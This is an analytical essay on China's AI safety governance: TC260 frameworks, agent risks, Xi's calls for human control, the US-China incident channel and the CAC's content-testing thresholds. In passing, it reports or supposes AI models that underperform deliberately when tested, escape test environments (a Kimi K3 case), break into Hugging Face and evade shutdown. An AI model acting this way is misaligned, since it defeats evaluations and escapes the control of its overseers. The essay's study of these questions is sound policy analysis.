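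Only the last of these is about loss of control. The other two would worry a government that feared its enemies even if it fully trusted its own AI systems. TC260 also writes that uneven progress in AI upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace, which reads like a concern about a country that is ahead. Chinese authorities are wary of closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). Concern about either runaway agents or the United States could explain the cyber passages, and officials probably had both in mind, so the passages are weak evidence of one motive over the other.

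### Illegal content, jobs and export controls

Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, several of them unrelated to catastrophe. Sheehan and Singer treat the party's ranking of these risks as an open question.

In 2024 TC260 listed threats to "ideological security" from AI-generated material, and "cognitive warfare", by which it meant fake news and swarms of social media bots that shape what people believe. Version 3.0 of its framework describes an attacker who tricks a model into bypassing its guardrails, and names the resulting output of illegal information as the harm. In China, illegal information can include political speech. The committee also says that false or biased training data can damage a model's value alignment. American researchers mostly use "alignment" for whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended. TC260 also uses it for whether the model gives acceptable answers,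 so a lab that reports progress on alignment to a Chinese official could mean either.

On jobs, TC260's 2024 framework had only a vague sentence about AI challenging the "traditional social order". The 2025 version said that labour was losing value as a factor of production and that demand for traditional labour would fall significantly, which is blunt for a body under a Communist Party regulator. It also warned that people who rely on AI would lose some of their ability to learn and create for themselves. These are concerns about social stability in a broad sense, though the passage doesn't mention protests or riots.

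TC260 has objected to **foreign export controls** as a supply-chain risk since the first version of its framework. In the 2024 English text, it wrote that certain countries *may* use export restrictions and other coercive measures to disrupt the global AI supply chain. In version 3.0, it states this as fact and adds services to the chips, software and tools that China could lose. It groups this risk with hidden backdoors in chips and faults in software components. The party's study guide to the plenum also favours Chinese-made parts on *anquan* (safety or security) grounds.

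The remedies in version 1.0 follow the same logic. TC260 called for joint development of AI chips, frameworks and software, for open-source releases and for more varied suppliers. It also told companies that provide models and algorithms abroad to obey export control requirements. The framework therefore treats other countries' export controls as a danger while telling companies to comply with China's own. By including this instruction in an *anquan* document, TC260 supports the kind of state influence over labs' technology transfers that rivalry would also produce.

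Commercial interest may also have shaped how TC260 treats open and closed models. It criticises closed models because the company alone designs their safety mechanisms, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers have promoted their open models partly by saying that security teams can inspect and modify them. TC260's criticism is fair, but it is also convenient for an industry that has built much of its foreign reputation on open models. TC260 does go on to list the weaknesses of open models.

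It is hard to know what officials mean when they say they are following the framework, because they could apply it correctly by deleting political answers from a chatbot, pushing a lab towards Huawei chips, or asking whether a model could help make a nerve agent.

### What TC260 asks of developers

The advice to developers in version 1.0 would be familiar to an engineer at an American lab. TC260 told developers to run regular safety tests with a stated aim and scope, test models in sandboxes, write detailed reports and propose improvements. It also told them to secure their training environments and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. Companies that offer AI services were to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to the authorities.

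In version 2.0, TC260 grouped more than thirty measures by the stages of an AI system's life, according to Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Some were practical additions, such as checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment. Others repeated earlier advice, such as returning to earlier versions of a system. Version 3.0 has separate guidelines for the same four stages: research and development, building and deployment, operation, and use.

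The main requests in version 3.0 divide up as follows:

- *Research.* Companies should build safety into the design and development of a product, and take the main responsibility for it. Officials and experts who explained the framework wanted tests that change as the technology does, in place of a single check.
- *Deployment.* The same duty continues through launch, operation and the withdrawal of a product. Companies should have internal rules and emergency procedures, so that they can find a problem, locate its source and deal with it.
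- *Open release.* TC260 wants stronger management of the open-source ecosystem. An interviewer on state television said that the framework also sets out prohibited acts for people who download and use open models, in a programme that 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reprinted.

The first two points come from 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio. According to the report, the government mostly improves rules, standards and monitoring while companies do the work. The framework is therefore on the first of the five steps of control.

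The prohibitions on using open models apply to the person who downloads a model, who might be anywhere in the world, and TC260 has no means of finding that person. A restriction on the lab that releases the model would be easier to enforce, but it would also reduce the influence China gains from its open models.

### Agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, such as searching the web, running programs or sending messages. Version 3.0 has an appendix on agents that is nine pages long in the Chinese text. TC260 lists four groups of risks to agents. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, or someone may steal its credentials. It may misunderstand its instructions or drift from its goal. Its tools may feed it false data. Someone may corrupt or steal its memory, which leads it to bad decisions later.

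TC260 is a cybersecurity committee, and these are mostly cybersecurity problems. They also matter for loss of control, because an agent with too many permissions can do far more damage before anyone stops it. TC260 treats robots similarly, warning, for example, that a fault in one machine could spread through a group of them in a warehouse or on a production line.

China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) excerpted an interview in which Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the new emphasis on agents. He said that models previously answered questions but agents now perform tasks, so their actions in virtual space have effects in the physical world. He called this a structural shift in governance.

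The government is also writing separate rules for agents, including guidelines from May 2026. According to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control*, these rules are meant to ensure that users keep the authority to decide what an agent does. That would be a sensible protection for someone whose agent is about to spend money or delete files, though it is narrower than the human control described in the frameworks. A user who approves each step can stop an agent that is acting against their wishes, but some users will approve a cyberattack because they want one. Inside a lab, the user is the lab itself, so a rule about users gives the state no extra control over what the lab trains.

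### A yardstick without the force of law

No version of the framework is binding. The CAC described version 2.0 as a technical document of the standards committee when announcing it (translation by Geopolitechs). Wen said that version 3.0 was not mandatory either, but that regulators could use it as a yardstick (标尺) when assessing companies. He also said that companies that follow it would gain users' trust.

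Labs have reason to follow TC260's framework even though it isn't binding. If an agent causes an accident, an inspector can ask whether the developer tested it in the way TC260 recommends. A developer that had ignored the advice would find it hard to defend itself, especially to a regulator whose approval it needs for its next product. For this reason, Chinese labs probably take the framework more seriously than its legal status requires.

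The framework is voluntary, as is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute, NIST, to which Sheehan and Singer compare it. They expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. In their example, TC260 called in 2024 for standards on labelling AI-generated content. Four months later it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and by October 2025 some of the labelling standards were final and in effect.

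Geopolitechs describes this as a deliberate choice by the CAC. After its rules on generative AI, the agency became cautious about issuing new binding rules and has kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. This lets the CAC change its advice every September without asking seven agencies to sign, and it gives the labs a year or more of warning about what might become compulsory.

The advice that becomes compulsory first is a better clue to official priorities than anything in the text. In the first version, the paragraph just before the one on labels was about dangerous systems. In it, TC260 recommended that the state register AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and require safety protection throughout their life cycle, including research and development. In November 2026, an NDRC official promised standards for the full life cycle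 of AI, an idea TC260 had published more than two years earlier.

The labels became binding within about a year, but the filing procedure still has no capability threshold. Labels help officials trace rumours and deepfakes, so this difference fits Sheehan and Singer's view that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. Technical difficulty probably also explains some of the delay, since labelling a video is simple, while experts in every country disagree about how to measure reasoning capacity and where to set the threshold. But that difficulty does not justify failing to choose even a rough threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

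### Does naming a risk lead to control of the labs?

For an official Chinese warning about recursive self-improvement to lead to state control of labs, officials would need to write it into a standard or a rule, say which models it covers, test those models and have the power to act on a bad result. They would also need to put this ahead of growth. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice, although the framework's technical detail made the rhetoric on safety look more serious.

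A capability threshold would be the easiest of these to recognise. The 2024 registration proposal came close to setting one, but TC260 gave no number or unit and did not say who would keep the register. The five risk grades do not replace a threshold. Officials could learn from an "extremely serious" grade that a model deserves more care, but without a rule attached, the grade would not oblige a lab to tell anyone that it had trained such a model.

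Version 1.0 contains no power to halt training. Version 2.0 includes circuit breakers, which a developer can build into a system and control itself. A lab that installed one would be better prepared for an accident, but the state gains control only if officials can order the lab to use it. Version 3.0 cannot give officials that power because it is guidance. Its governing principles do call for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, an apparent acknowledgment that guidance will not be enough.

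Work on testing has gone further. In version 2.0, TC260 called for a system to assess AI safety. Li Yangchun works at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the two CAC bodies that worked on version 3.0. He told 央广网, China National Radio's website, that such a system would have three layers, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. If spot checks became routine for frontier models, officials would be inspecting the labs on safety grounds for the first time. That would clearly tighten state control, though officials would still be far from deciding what a lab trains.

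Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, was less satisfied. He told the same outlet that compliance testing was incomplete. He wanted regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. These tests would be useful, but they would not measure whether a model could design a pathogen or copy itself to another server. A guardrail test might show whether the model refuses to help design a pathogen.

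TC260's own examples also cast doubt on relying on tests at all. If some models deliberately do worse when they notice they are being tested, a dangerous model could pass the company's assessment, the third party's verification and the regulator's spot check. The committee acknowledges that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less valid. An official who took that seriously would want to see how a lab trains its models and how they behave in everyday use inside the company, which would require far more access than a spot check provides.

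## Do China's leaders believe that AI could escape human control?

China's leaders probably believe that AI could escape human control, though they have given up little because of that belief so far. Xi Jinping publicly called for human control of AI at least three times between July and November 2026, and both scientists who have briefed the Politburo on AI have warned about its dangers. But the same leaders want faster growth and a stronger position against the United States, and calling for human control can help strengthen that position. Outsiders can only infer what the leaders believe from evidence such as whom they were addressing and what they gave up afterwards.

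### What Xi has said

The Politburo's study session of 25 April 2025 is better evidence than any speech to foreigners, because Xi was talking to China's own leadership. State media published a summary, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (CSET, 2025). Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities.

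He raised this late in his remarks, after discussing chips, basic research, data, finance and talent, and telling his colleagues how to "win superiority in the field of AI". He also used "controllable" to describe both AI itself and technology that China can make without foreigners. The party's study guide to the plenum uses the word in the second sense too.

The Politburo summary doesn't spell out the unprecedented risks or mention loss of control. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, still thought Xi's remarks on safety went further than those of 2018, and possibly further than any he had made before. The contributor noticed that they resembled papers the China AI Safety and Development Association had circulated at the Paris AI summit that February. The association wanted early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential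 risks to humans. The summary mentions early warning but not catastrophe. The omission may just reflect the usual vagueness of party prose, or the leaders may have liked the idea of early warning without sharing the association's fear of catastrophe.

Xi was more explicit fifteen months later, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", then called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", in the official English version (Xi, 2026). The list of measures is almost the same as in 2025, so this is a settled position, but the explicit statement that humans must control AI is new.

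But Xi was also talking about people misusing AI, since he mentioned abuse and malicious use in the same sentence. In the next he objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that Chinese officials often make about American chip restrictions. The occasion was also diplomatic. China was celebrating the launch of its World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took his presence as a sign that Beijing was making AI a central part of its geopolitical strategy. Promising controllable AI is a good way for China to promote its models to other countries.

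Xi repeated the message to President Trump, who was less receptive. In Washington in September, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, though Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears about the technology, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Xi urged the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together, while Trump spoke against global rules, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Trump was unlikely to reward Xi for this, but other governments were listening, and the contrast made China look good.

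The most dramatic language comes from below the top leadership. After TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of its 2025 framework, the CAC published an expert's interpretation on its website. The Straits Times reports that the expert saw the principle as a guard against threats to human survival and mentioned a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose". The CAC is unlikely to publish an embarrassing reading of its own framework, so this shows that the idea is respectable among regulators, but not that Xi believes it.

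### How scientists reach the leadership

According to ChinaTalk, party staff choose the expert who will lecture the Politburo and work on the text with them, and there can be up to three dress rehearsals. One professor said he prepared for more than three months. By the time it is delivered, the lecture contains roughly what Xi expects to hear, so the choice of scientist is more revealing than the lecture itself, which is poor evidence that a scientist changed Xi's mind.

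Gao Wen, who gave the AI lecture in 2018, co-wrote a paper three years later on countermeasures to the security risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental work. He also directs a Shenzhen laboratory with military ties. Zheng Nanning, the lecturer in 2025, works on computer vision and has called AI a double-edged sword, noting that people have used technology to cause disasters before. Neither man opposes advanced AI. Zheng has described giving machines self-awareness as one of the field's major challenges, while TC260's first framework listed something close to this as a danger.

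Other scientists have different connections to China's leaders. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, is a leading Chinese participant in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists discuss catastrophic risks. Xi has praised him highly in a personal letter, but may have done so simply because Yao has trained many of China's best computer scientists. Xue Lan, a public policy professor at Tsinghua, has lectured at three Politburo sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. Xi's 2025 remarks used two terms from that field, "early warning" and "emergency response", but this is weak evidence of Xue's influence because Chinese officials also use them for floods and epidemics.

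One of Xue's ideas about AI safety may have reached Xi and become an argument for exporting Chinese AI. Xue was the lead author of a report that called AI safety a global public good, because every country gains when one of them prevents a disaster. In April 2025 Xi called AI itself an international public good. ChinaTalk's contributor pointed out that Xi was talking about spreading the benefits of the technology, especially to poorer countries.

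In May 2023, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu now at Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng spoke about the risk of extinction at the UN Security Council two months later. The party can silence scientists, so their freedom to speak means that officials at least tolerate the idea, but it doesn't show that anyone senior acts on their advice.

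China also has a counterpart to Western governments' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which circulated the papers in Paris. In 2025 the ChinaTalk contributor saw it mostly as a talk shop for dealing with foreigners.

### Growth first, and a "Cold War" reply

In Shanghai, the first of Xi's four points was innovation and growth, and the second was risk. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability, but he did not suggest that AI development might have to slow down.

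Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that Chinese leaders and technology bosses stayed quiet about runaway AI in September 2026 while their American and European counterparts were sounding the alarm, and that the party worries mainly about its grip on politics. "Quiet" is fair for the bosses but less so for Xi, given his speech in July. The claim about the party's main worry is also open to question. The Politburo held a session on governing the internet in November 2025, and CSET's introduction to its translation, *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (CSET, 2025), concludes that Xi seemed to see AI as more of a help than a threat to the party's control of the internet. Perhaps he wasn't greatly alarmed by either runaway AI or its threat to the party's grip on politics.

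An NDRC official has also boasted that a Chinese model helped in an international incident. This was probably the loss-of-control incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

The harshest evidence is the reaction of Chinese state media and the Foreign Ministry to an essay that Dario Amodei, who runs the American lab Anthropic, published on 12 September. The essay called for slower development at the frontier, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed it. Within two days the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). China Daily wrote that Amodei wanted "to blunt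 China's AI advance" (Morales, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry accused him of fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026).

Amodei also wanted Washington to tighten chip controls on China and crack down on Chinese labs that allegedly trained their models on American ones, and he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Chinese state media would have attacked these positions whatever their editors thought about runaway AI. Trump also brushed aside calls for a slowdown, citing America's lead over China as a reason.

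Still, a badly frightened government could have welcomed the slower pace while rejecting the chip controls. The Global Times dismissed the whole safety argument as a pretext, yet warned in the same editorial that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control" in AI development around the world. Its editors used the danger to argue for including China but rejected it as a reason to slow down, which suggests that they were treating it as a talking point.

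### Cheap and costly signals

Political scientists who study how governments judge each other's intentions separate cheap signals from costly ones. A bluffing government can send a cheap signal as easily as a sincere government can, but it would lose more than it gained by sending a costly one. James Fearon, who worked out much of the theory in the 1990s, described two ways to make a signal costly. A government can use up resources immediately, for example by moving troops, or it can commit itself in a way that would make backing down damaging later.

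Signals that require little sacrifice can be true, but they don't help distinguish leaders who believe AI could escape human control from leaders who only pretend to. Acts that require more sacrifice can also mislead, because a government may have another motive for them, as China's probably did for the reported passport restrictions at DeepSeek.

| What Beijing did | What it cost | Value as evidence of belief |
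|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches to foreign audiences, 2026 | Almost nothing, and they helped China's diplomacy | Low |
| The Politburo session, April 2025 | Little, though officials can now cite Xi when they ask for safety work | Modest |
| Safety frameworks and the commentary on AI "breaking loose" | Experts' time; companies need not comply | Modest |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Engineering work for developers, much of which also makes a better product | Modest |
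| The dialogue and incident channel with the United States, September 2026 | Little until somebody has to report an incident | Low so far |
| Stopping a Chinese frontier model because it might cause a catastrophe | Growth, and ground lost to American labs | High, if it happened |

The agent guidelines are the most practical of these measures. The Straits Times reports that under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that "operational loss of control" is listed among the security risks. But a company that sells agents needs to do most of this anyway, because customers generally don't want agents that delete their files.

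The **dialogue with the United States** began with an American proposal. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September that the two countries set up such a system. The proposal left out chip controls, and Beijing had not answered by the next day. By 26 September the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits, with a round planned for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

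Beijing's quick agreement suggests that it had no strong objection, but it is weaker evidence that China's leaders believe AI could escape human control, since they were accepting another government's idea. The two sides also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so Chinese officials may have seen the AI channel as one more way to manage a tense relationship. Chinese officials described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), which sounds more like interest in growth than alarm.

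Using the channel would be risky for China. If a Chinese lab lost control of a model, officials would have to admit it to the government most eager to restrict Chinese AI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models. That could become risky too, because a country that explains its tests reveals some of what it knows about its own models.

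After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Xi and Trump had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that Washington had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week. If Bessent's account is right, Xi did not make the agreement conditional on chips, which is slight evidence that he was sincere. But the party has always insisted on commanding the army itself, so it would be very unlikely to give that command to a machine even if it had no fear of losing control of AI.

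### What the labs do

If China's leaders were pressing their worries on AI companies, the companies' safety work should show it. So far there is more evidence of promises than of results. Zhipu, now Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish a framework by February 2025 setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Zhipu missed the February deadline. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed separate commitments from a Chinese industry alliance, covering safety testing and transparency.

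In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a more detailed plan. Their framework has "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It is similar to what the safety association had proposed in Paris, and it doesn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

Chinese officials allow outside testing for dangerous abilities but do not require it. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission third-party safety assessments and include a role for outside researchers in auditing open models. Anthropic advocates placing independent monitors inside AI labs, but China had not proposed this as of September 2026. A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer found that a growing number of Chinese organisations were evaluating AI safety, but judged that China was behind the United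 States in evaluating frontier risks.

Foreigners test Chinese models too. British evaluators reported in August 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment.

### Sincerity or strategy?

The best case that China's leaders are sincere starts with the party's desire for control. Sheehan and Singer remark that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. A party that wants a cell in every workplace has an unusually good reason to fear that. Xi raised the risks with his own Politburo, where he had little need to impress foreigners, and he has become more specific since. Even before then, the China Media Project had noted that Politburo members were acknowledging possible disasters for humanity. The leaders could also be sincere without having made sacrifices to reduce the risk. American labs are ahead, so Chinese officials may expect the danger to appear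 there first, and slowing down unilaterally would not protect China from an American model.

Sceptics can point out that officials quickly made labels on AI-generated content compulsory but have left TC260's capability threshold voluntary. Talk of human control also makes Xi look responsible next to Trump and gives China an argument against being denied chips and excluded from rule-making. In 2025 a ChinaTalk contributor wrote that China's actions would show whether it was serious about the risks, and most of its actions since then have been documents and meetings.

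China's leaders probably believe that AI could escape human control, but they probably also think that China can wait before taking expensive steps to prevent it. The sceptics have the better evidence on the leaders' priorities, but that doesn't make the leaders insincere, since people often put off such steps even when they believe in the danger.

Suppose a Chinese frontier model passed every check on political content, but testers found that it could evade shutdown. The official response would be strong evidence of whether China's leaders fear loss of control or just find it useful to say they do. Officials who feared it would order the lab to stop running the model, including internally, until it had fixed the problem, even if an American competitor was already selling one just as capable. If they only stopped the lab from publishing the weights, they might just be keeping a valuable model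 away from foreigners.

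## How does fear for political and social stability shape the rules on AI models?

China's binding rules on AI models mostly concern what the models tell people. A service needs official permission if it could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and much of the testing before release checks its answers for political and other offences. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the most detailed recent account of the fear behind these rules in an article on AI published in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026.

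### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's article lists six risks in this order:

1. *Political security.* "Hostile forces" can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Chen wrote that this was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", as translated by Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.
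2. *Cyberattacks.* AI makes it faster and cheaper to find and exploit software flaws, which endangers power grids and other critical systems. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China.
3. *Espionage.* Foreign agencies collect data with AI tools, and Chinese users paste sensitive material into foreign chatbots. Open-source agents can also leak data or let outsiders take over a device.
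4. *Foreign monopoly.* Countries that lead in AI use export controls, industry standards and closed models to keep others behind.
5. *Social governance.* Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can worsen prejudice, and automated decisions leave it unclear who is responsible. The law is struggling to keep up.
6. *War.* Whoever has the better algorithms can see and strike more accurately. Chen's example was the American and Israeli war with Iran.

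Most of the six dangers Chen lists come from an enemy who uses AI, and none is about an AI system that people can no longer stop. A Bloomberg report, carried in Business Standard as *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), fairly concluded that Chen views AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

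The order of the list is weaker evidence than it looks, because Xi's doctrine of "holistic national security" treats political security as the foundation of every other kind, and a minister writing about threats will normally start there. The revised Cybersecurity Law, which also covers AI, now requires cybersecurity work to follow both the doctrine and the party's leadership, as Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who analysed the 2023 rules, explained on the Global Times website.

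Chen's job also affects what he notices. Twelve days before Chen's article appeared, Wang Lihong, a senior official in the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, gave reporters a list of five AI risks, which the state broadcaster published in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (央视新闻, 2026). Wang included "extreme loss of control" in the second risk, citing models that had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems. Harmful content was only part of the fourth. Wang, whose agency runs China's online censorship, therefore sounded more worried about runaway AI than the head of state security did, though Wang works on network security and was speaking at a cybersecurity event.

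### How a chatbot could weaken the party

Chinese censors have long relied on finding and deleting posts and punishing the people who wrote them. That is harder when one person can use AI to generate thousands of different messages that seem to come from different people. In *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Cowhig (2026) introduces his translation of Chen's article with the example of persuasive text that seems human-written and is cheap enough to produce on an industrial scale.

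The party worries about people acting together as well as about what they believe. A 2026 article in the CAC's magazine reviewing a year of online content control listed viral spread, covert mobilisation and precisely targeted infiltration among the risks. In a 2013 study of Chinese social media, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors tolerated much criticism of the government but deleted posts that might lead to collective action. A bot network that could organise a protest would therefore worry officials more than one that only posted complaints about them.

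**Foreign training data.** AI models learn from text, and much of that text comes from outside China's censorship. A Chinese lab can therefore train a model that can describe what happened around Tiananmen Square in 1989 without intending to. Wang accused unnamed countries of using their advantage in training data for "values infiltration" (价值观渗透). The Global Times had already listed "ideological infiltration" among the new problems of generative AI in its report on a cybersecurity conference in January 2026. This fear is awkward for the labs because a model trained only on approved Chinese text would be much less capable.

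**Persuasive answers.** Generative AI passed 700 million users in China in June 2026, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). Chen gives a lower figure, over 500 million, for users of AI products. About 76% use AI mainly to ask questions. Censors can remove pages from a search engine one at a time, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user in private, so there is no public post to delete. It can also answer follow-up questions and argue back.

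This last fear gives officials the best reason to regulate the labs themselves, because the labs' own products cause the problem. Rules for Chinese labs do much less to counter the hostile forces in Chen's article, because a foreign intelligence service can write rumours with an American model, or with a Chinese one that it has downloaded and altered.

### Job losses

Wang also told reporters that AI was speeding up economic restructuring and reducing demand for traditional labour. Chen's six risks do not include job losses, although officials have worried about mass unemployment for decades because people without work share grievances and have time to protest.

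By contrast, the State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan is meant to spread AI through factories, farms, services and government offices. Cowhig's summary lists employment and human-machine cooperation under public welfare, so the planners had considered jobs but still wanted faster adoption.

The rules on AI models do not slow this down. A lab that files a chatbot with regulators does not have to estimate how many workers it will replace. Where officials have acted, they have mainly used labour law. In December 2025, for example, Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators found that a company had unlawfully dismissed a map-data worker after automating the job. Rulings like that put the cost on employers. If layoffs became a serious threat to stability, officials could restrict who uses AI and for what, without taking more control of the labs that build it.

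### What the CAC gave up in 2023, and what it kept

The CAC published a draft of its rules on generative AI in April 2023. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August. A comparison of the two shows what officials were willing to give up for the sake of growth:

- *Accuracy.* In the draft, generated content had to be true and accurate, which no lab could have guaranteed because models invent facts. The final text requires "effective measures" to make content more accurate and reliable.
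- *Training data.* Providers would have had to guarantee that their data were true, accurate, objective and diverse. Now they must take steps to improve it.
- *Corrections.* The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final rules have no deadline, though the provider must still stop the output, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.
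- *Scope.* The draft covered companies that developed generative AI products as well as those that used them to serve the public. The final rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

The final text kept almost all of the draft's political rules. Both versions require generated content to reflect "core socialist values", the party's official list of public virtues, and forbid calls to overthrow the socialist system or break up the country. The final text also forbids content that harms China's image. The CAC loosened the engineering requirements and deadlines, where the draft would have hurt the industry most.

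The final text also narrowed the requirement for a security assessment, which the draft had imposed on every provider before it could serve the public. Only services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力) need one, and a chatbot for the public easily qualifies. The phrase comes from 2018 rules for forums, chat groups, live streaming and similar services. It is the best evidence in the measures of what the CAC feared, because it makes the duty depend on a product's potential political effect.

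### Keyword lists, test questions and pass rates

The Interim Measures do not specify how many bad answers a model may give. TC260 set those limits in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, which CSET has translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The government used it as the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which it issued in April 2025 and which took effect that November (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The "T" means the standard is only recommended, but labs can't safely ignore it because the offices that handle filings use it to judge applications.

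The main thresholds in TC260-003 are these:

| What the lab checks | Minimum size | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| List of forbidden keywords | 10,000 words, updated weekly | None |
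| Bank of test questions | 2,000 questions, updated monthly | None |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the formal rules still included the 4,000-item check with its 96% pass mark, the 2,000 questions and the 95% refusal rate.

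The test questions have to cover 31 risks. Eight come under core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, extremism and false information, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Each of these 17 needs at least 50 test questions, compared with 20 for each of the others, which concern business ethics, the rights of individuals, and accuracy in uses such as medicine. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the list in TC260's draft largely followed earlier rules on online content, in some cases with more detail.

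Under the last row of the table, a chatbot that stayed politically safe by refusing to discuss China at all would fail. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and culture. The party wants people who ask about these subjects to get an acceptable answer, which takes more work than blocking the topic.

CSET's translators used "safety" in the title of the standard, but CSET explains in a note that the Chinese authors used "security" in their own English title. "Security" fits the eight political risks better.

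### A new chatbot, from training data to release

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot built on a model of its own.

The lab starts by collecting training text. Under the standard's forerunner, it samples each source and drops any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It must not train on information the authorities have blocked under China's cybersecurity laws, and if it uses foreign text, it should balance this with Chinese sources. A separate draft standard on training data, also translated by CSET, sets requirements for keyword lists and for the models that separate acceptable from unacceptable text. The CAC normally sees none of this work, so it cannot refuse anything at this stage.

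Then the lab trains the model and has people rate its answers, so that the model learns which ones to prefer. The regulator is still not involved, so the lab could finish the most capable model in China and use it internally indefinitely without telling the CAC.

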